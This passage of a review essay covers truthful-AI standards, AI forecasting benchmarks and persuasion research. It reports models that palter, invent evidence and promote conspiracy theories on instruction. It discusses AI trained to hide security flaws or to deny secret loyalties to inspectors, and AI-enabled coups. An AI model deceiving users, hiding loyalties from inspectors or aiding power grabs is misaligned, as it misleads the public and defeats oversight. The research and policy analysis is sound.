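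Finnveden expects experiments on which arguments lead people towards the truth to stay useful for longer than experiments on AI alone. He also considers them more pressing, because researchers can't wipe people's memories to test them on past events.

### A design for learning to forecast

The essay develops one project, AI forecasting, in detail. Finnveden groups forecasts by how far into the future they extend, because that determines how much a system can learn from its mistakes.

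For very short-term forecasts, AI systems could write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, other systems could answer them, and others could read the paper and mark the answers. This would produce enough data to train forecasters directly, even if nobody could put into words what the forecasters had learned.

Forecasts of one to twelve months produce much less data. Developers could instead tell different systems to reason in different ways, check that they did, and compare their scores. They could then teach the most successful methods to other systems.

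For forecasts more than a year ahead, results come too late to train on, so the systems would need feedback from people. People could learn from the medium-range experiments which kinds of reasoning to reward, as long as the lessons were intelligible. For example, they could apply the lesson "arguments from analogy tend to work poorly" to a forecast for 2050, but they could not draw such a lesson from a successful 100,000-word prompt that no human understands.

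Finnveden would also have a team try to make the medium-range systems subtly misleading. If people with AI advice fell for terrible forecasts, he would assume that a scheming AI could fool them about the longer term too. The design still works only if lessons from forecasts of a few months also apply to forecasts of decades, which the medium-range results cannot establish.

### Testing forecasters on the past

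Past-casting could help with that. Researchers would train a model only on text from before some date, then ask it about later events. A capable model that had seen nothing from the last 30 years could make 30-year forecasts that researchers could score immediately.

Later information is hard to keep out. A news article with an old date may include a later update that reveals the answer. To date a page, researchers can look for it in old copies of the web, check its metadata or ask an AI to guess its age. Dating a new page as old is a worse error than dating an old page as new, because the model may learn the answer rather than just lose some text. One team allowed only a few websites with reliable dates, so its system could not use most of the web. For forecasts over a century, developers would need a lot of artificial text to make up for the shortage of old documents, and the models generating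 it would already contain information about how things turned out.

Even small leaks can matter. A review called *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that scored 0.108 on past questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. These are Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. If a leaked answer cut a question's score from 0.111 to zero, leaks on about 3% of questions would explain the whole difference. That is possible, since a system may read many search results for each question.

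Developers can already past-cast over short periods with ordinary models, because their training data ends some months before the present. In 2026, Forethought still listed models with strict historical cutoffs as a useful investment. Until such models are good enough, the strongest evidence comes from questions about events that haven't happened yet.

### AI against expert forecasters

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses such questions. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes how its software collects new ones every day from nine sources, including prediction markets. This is close to the automatic question-writing that Finnveden wanted. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute projected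 that AI would catch up in late 2026.

By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

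Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes this comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. ForecastBench also showed systems the current market price on some questions, and one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price, so parity on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement.

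Metaculus provides a better comparison because it recruits professional forecasters for each tournament and hides their forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten professionals with the combined forecasts of the ten best bots on 99 questions. In the scores below, zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
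|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead in the latest tournament was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he changed his mind within a year about whether AI was close to human performance, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

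AI has therefore roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, which are the short and medium ranges of Finnveden's design. Nobody has comparable results for the long-range questions he cares about most.

### Whether people would use it

AI forecasts have become cheap. Alexander paid one company $8 to estimate the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within five minutes, its system produced an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement between these estimates is mildly reassuring, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

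Other tools have received less attention. *Hackathon categories*, an undated brief for a programming event, proposes a "crux finder" that would interview two people separately to work out why they disagree, and a public website that would score AI models for flattery. Forethought believes developers could build many such tools with current models but haven't yet put in the effort. It expects AI to do more of the development, which would leave trust as the harder problem.

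Human forecasters have shown for years that careful probabilities are useful, yet few institutions have adopted their methods. Finnveden guesses that the methods helped, but not enough for outsiders who used them to outcompete experienced professionals, and that professions change their habits slowly. He expects AI to spread more easily because people already measure its performance in numbers, and because its other advantages will eventually give institutions strong reasons to use it. Even so, he is only somewhat convinced that impressive demonstrations would lead people to invest in AI for reasoning.

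There are some early signs of use. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, publishes forecasts from three AI companies beside those of experts. Alexander thinks businesses and investors will adopt AI forecasts first, but he is pessimistic about politics. He says governments already pursue policies that no honest expert supports, and he sees people post false claims online that the AI on their phones would have corrected. Finnveden's reply explains why a company that loses money from bad forecasts might switch to AI, but it gives less reason to expect the same of politicians who benefit from a mistaken belief.

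## Whether the proposals would hold against powerful actors

A company or government that gains from deceiving people can get around a truthfulness standard by misleading them with true statements, using uncertified AI, or taking control of the body that judges what is true. It may also be able to seize power without persuading the public of anything.

### Whether a rule against falsehoods stops deception

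Evans and colleagues argue that a truthful system is of limited use for deceiving people. Its operator can still choose the topic and the slant, but can't make it invent evidence.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested something close to this claim. Across four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and to rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to a model with web search that also checked the AI's claims. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

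| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after AI argued for the theory | Belief after AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, but instructing the model to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and barely affected its ability to argue against them. This supports Evans and colleagues, especially because the researchers changed only the prompt.

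Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to promote a theory it was supposed to promote, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the opposite. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Where the model kept promoting the theory, it retained 64% of the standard model's effect. A deceiver who could prevent these failures might therefore lose only about a third of the model's persuasive power. The loss could be larger across all theories, since the model may have kept promoting mainly those for which accurate facts were easiest to present misleadingly.

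A model can mislead people a great deal with true statements. It can stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side so that they imply a false one. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. They found that in the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations in favour of a theory, belief still rose by 11.5 points, almost exactly the average for that model.

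The 2021 standard permits paltering and relies on suspicious users to expose it with follow-up questions. But these participants showed few signs of suspicion. In the first two experiments, they thought the AI that promoted conspiracy theories had better arguments, gave them more new information and was less adversarial than the AI that argued against the theories.

The fourth experiment used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. These are the results when the researchers told each model to promote a theory:

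| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but someone who wants to deceive people can use a different one. Claude's rate of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini, yet it was at least as persuasive. This is another sign that banning falsehoods removes only some of a model's ability to mislead.

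After the conversations that promoted a theory, a second AI told participants that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory then fell to 5.8 points below its starting level in the first experiment and 3.2 points below in the second. To correct people this way outside a laboratory, someone would first have to find out who had been talking to which AI.

Participants were also more careful about what they would repeat. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social-media posts before and after the conversation. The share willing to post in favour of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points when AI argued against it, but no model raised that share by more than 8.8 points when arguing for it, and even that increase was not quite statistically significant. False beliefs might therefore spread less than the changes in private belief suggest, though this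 offers less protection for decisions that people make in private, such as how to vote.

### Deceivers who use uncertified AI

An operator who doesn't want a truthful model can delete the instruction to be truthful. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this and present their instruction as a proof of concept that determined actors could get around. A certified model would be harder to alter, but there may be many AI developers, and some will sell models to people who want to deceive.

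Evans and colleagues propose walled gardens as a defense against deceptive AI. These are platforms that admit only certified AI, much as an app store admits only approved apps. People could also have their own truthful assistants screen out messages from uncertified systems. A deceiver could still build a lying AI but would have trouble reaching people with it.

An AI could evade the truthfulness standard by posing as a human, because the standard doesn't apply to humans. "Truthful AI" (2021) treats this as a separate problem. To prevent it, a platform would need to confirm that an account belongs to a person, but a strict check would make it harder for whistleblowers and dissidents to write anonymously. A looser check might still be worthwhile if it made creating large numbers of fake people expensive.

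Walled gardens also give power to whoever runs them, so they offer little protection from a platform's owner, or from a government that can tell the owner which certificates to accept. In an online discussion of the paper in 2021, one reader feared that each major ideology would end up with its own AI systems, platforms and evaluators. Most people don't fully agree with any of these ideologies, so they would have to put up with some propaganda whichever they chose. Someone replied that standards could be optional and that people could choose among competing evaluators. The reader thought that free choice would be enough to produce the split, even without government involvement.

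This reader preferred banning or regulating AI that developers optimise for persuasion, especially on political subjects. A regulator could then examine what a system was trained to do without having to decide whether its claims were true. But a rule about training would miss a lot, because a better prompt alone made models considerably more persuasive in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

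### Who decides what is true

*Truthful AI* (2021) warns of capture, in which a group that wants something other than truth gains control of a body that judges what is true. Such a group could use the standard to censor its opponents and have AI spread its propaganda. The paper also warns that evaluators could, without any bad intent, entrench mistakes in today's consensus and make them harder to correct.

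Evans and colleagues suggest several safeguards. AI systems should always be allowed to disagree with the evaluators if they add suitable caveats, so that an unpopular view never disappears entirely. Evaluators should be able to depart from their past rulings to correct errors. There should also be several evaluators, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia, open-source software projects or prediction markets. Decentralised evaluators would be harder for a group to capture because they depend on many people who live in different places and are hard to identify.

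The right to disagree if one adds caveats is only useful if the people judging the caveats are fair. One commenter pointed out that people often dispute whether a question is controversial, and that partisans may see even careful dissent as bad faith. A captured evaluator could likewise call the dissent bad faith and the caveats inadequate.

Another reader thought the paper too optimistic about decentralised bodies. Programmers can soon find out whether code works by running it, and prediction markets need questions that will be settled reasonably soon, but neither method can tell us why some groups in society do better than others. On such questions, the reader argued, nobody knows much about how to keep any evaluator free of political control, and many people already accuse Wikipedia and universities of left-wing bias. A defender of the paper agreed that it was useful to distinguish questions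 that can be settled quickly from those that can't, but thought some academic disciplines did fairly well at finding the truth on complex subjects.

The paper's concern about the safeguard of having several evaluators was that at least one was more likely to be captured. A commenter replied that almost all influential bodies were already captured to some degree, and that the reason to have many evaluators was that one might escape capture. Users would still have to work out which one to trust.

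Others replied that capture is a matter of degree, and that researchers could measure what share of an evaluator's judgements were wrong because of bias. Most questions people ask AI have little to do with politics. Someone might ask whether a doctor has the right expertise or whether they would regret renting a flat, and only an extremely biased evaluator would distort the answers. On a more contested subject, the user could ask the AI for the best opposing argument and for the biases that might affect its answer.

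The reader who had raised the objection was not satisfied, because learning to satisfy a biased evaluator might change what the AI was trying to do. It might learn to advance a political agenda, and could then manipulate answers on apparently unrelated subjects, or even hide security flaws in code it wrote for certain users. Or it might sincerely try to tell the truth but reason in a very strange way, which could go wrong in ways nobody can predict.

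This was speculation in 2021, but later work by Evans's group has made it more plausible by showing that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in others. The group's best-known experiment used insecure code, though, and mild political bias in the training might not have a similar effect.

### Whether people would trust AI too much

Another objection was that the standard might make people trust AI that doesn't deserve it. If there were no standard, AI trained to get clicks would say so many false things that people would learn to ignore it. But under a standard, politicians and company bosses might set up prestigious "Ministries of Truth" and train AI to follow a party line. People would believe this AI because it was certified, even though it would be no more truthful.

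Cotton-Barratt, Evans and their co-authors responded to this in an online question session, *AMA on Truthful AI* (2021). They expected some regulation of AI falsehoods to come anyway, and wanted the people who designed it to understand the trade-offs. Evans doubted that AI would be so obviously unreliable without a standard, because systems that constantly say wild things aren't much use. He added that human charlatans keep devoted followers, and that AI charlatans would be able to experiment more. A co-author was sceptical of leaving any problem unsolved for fear that people would become complacent, and thought it usually better to fix the falsehoods and then deal with the complacency. The questioner broadly accepted these answers, but still expected regulation inspired by the paper to differ little from what would have happened without it.

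The conspiracy experiments suggest that Evans was right to doubt that people would learn to ignore unreliable AI. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose after the conversations, and it rose slightly more among people whom the AI had just misled. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. A certificate that increased trust without improving accuracy could therefore do real damage.

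One critic proposed calling AI systems that meet the standard "credible" rather than "truthful" to reduce that danger. A standard can require only that a system satisfies its evaluators, and developers will find the easiest way to do that, which may not be to tell the truth. "Credible" would therefore be more accurate, and might lead fewer people to trust the systems blindly. The change would be easy to make, but users will probably care more about whether an AI has a certificate than about what the certificate is called.

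Finnveden was wary of legislation by 2024, and in his January list he warned that even laws against blatant falsehoods carry risks. Someone has to decide which falsehoods are blatant, and a government may be quicker to apply that label to its critics' claims than to its own.

### The American order on "truth-seeking" AI

A government has since written a truth requirement for AI. President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars models from manipulating their answers in favour of "ideological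 dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

Most of the order's truth-seeking principle matches what Evans and colleagues propose. The problem is that the order also counts the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. Researchers study and dispute these concepts, but the order treats them as ideology before any evaluator has assessed a statement about them. Under the 2021 paper's proposals, an AI system could support or question these concepts with suitable caveats.

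The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that is milder than the order's title suggests. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts, but they check compliance mainly by asking for documents, such as the company's acceptable use policy and a description of the model. They must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. A company that fails to comply and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the system. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

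The order's stated justification is that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Its supporters can cite a real failure, in which Google's image generator changed the race of historical figures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, called the policy an attempt at censorship. It argued that companies seeking government contracts would also change the models everyone else uses, and that they might drop work on reducing bias that had made their models more accurate.

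Disclosure rules limit how much officials can demand. But the order has no independent evaluator, no definition of negligence and no published method for scoring a statement, so a company can't be sure in advance what will count as a violation. The safest course is to avoid answers that might annoy whichever administration is in power. A later administration could keep the same two principles and change the list of dogmas.

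### Seizing power without deceiving the public

All of this assumes that controlling what people believe is an important way to gain power, but Finnveden has also written about ways that don't depend on it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. People who try to seize power have always needed others to fight for them and run the government, and those people can refuse. If AI can do this work, a leader no longer needs their consent. The 2021 paper applies the same reasoning to liars, who might no longer need human helpers.

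Davidson and his co-authors worry about three developments. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which might go unnoticed until armed forces and government departments depended on those systems. A few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, designing weapons and breaking into computers.

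A truthfulness standard would do little to stop a president who openly orders machines to obey him. It might help somewhat with secret loyalties, because a system that has one must lie or refuse to answer when an inspector asks about it. But the inspector can't prove the lie without other evidence, and a good enough saboteur would train the system to deny the loyalty convincingly. Exclusive access to AI is a harder problem still, because a plotter wants accurate advice as much as anyone does, and a perfectly truthful AI could tell him which generals were likely to resist.

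The coup paper's remedies are therefore mostly about control of AI. Developers and governments should set rules against AI helping with coups and apply those rules to their own leaders. Independent experts should inspect systems for secret loyalties. Armed forces should avoid depending on a single AI supplier, and several independent parties should have access to the most capable systems.

Sharing access fits with Finnveden's view that governments, companies and opposition parties should get strong AI advice at about the same time. If only the government had it, ministers could out-plan everyone who was supposed to hold them to account. An opposition party with advice of similar quality could spot a dangerous change to the law early and explain it to the public. A non-partisan agency like the one Finnveden proposes could do some of this for legislators, but a determined government might capture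 or close it, so rivals would still want their own advice.

Wider access also brings risks, because each additional group with a very capable model could misuse it or let someone steal it. An opposition party with good advice may foresee a coup and still lack the force to stop it. And if every party gets its advice from the same company, one secret loyalty could compromise all of them. To keep each other in check, they would need different suppliers, or enough expertise to inspect the one they share.
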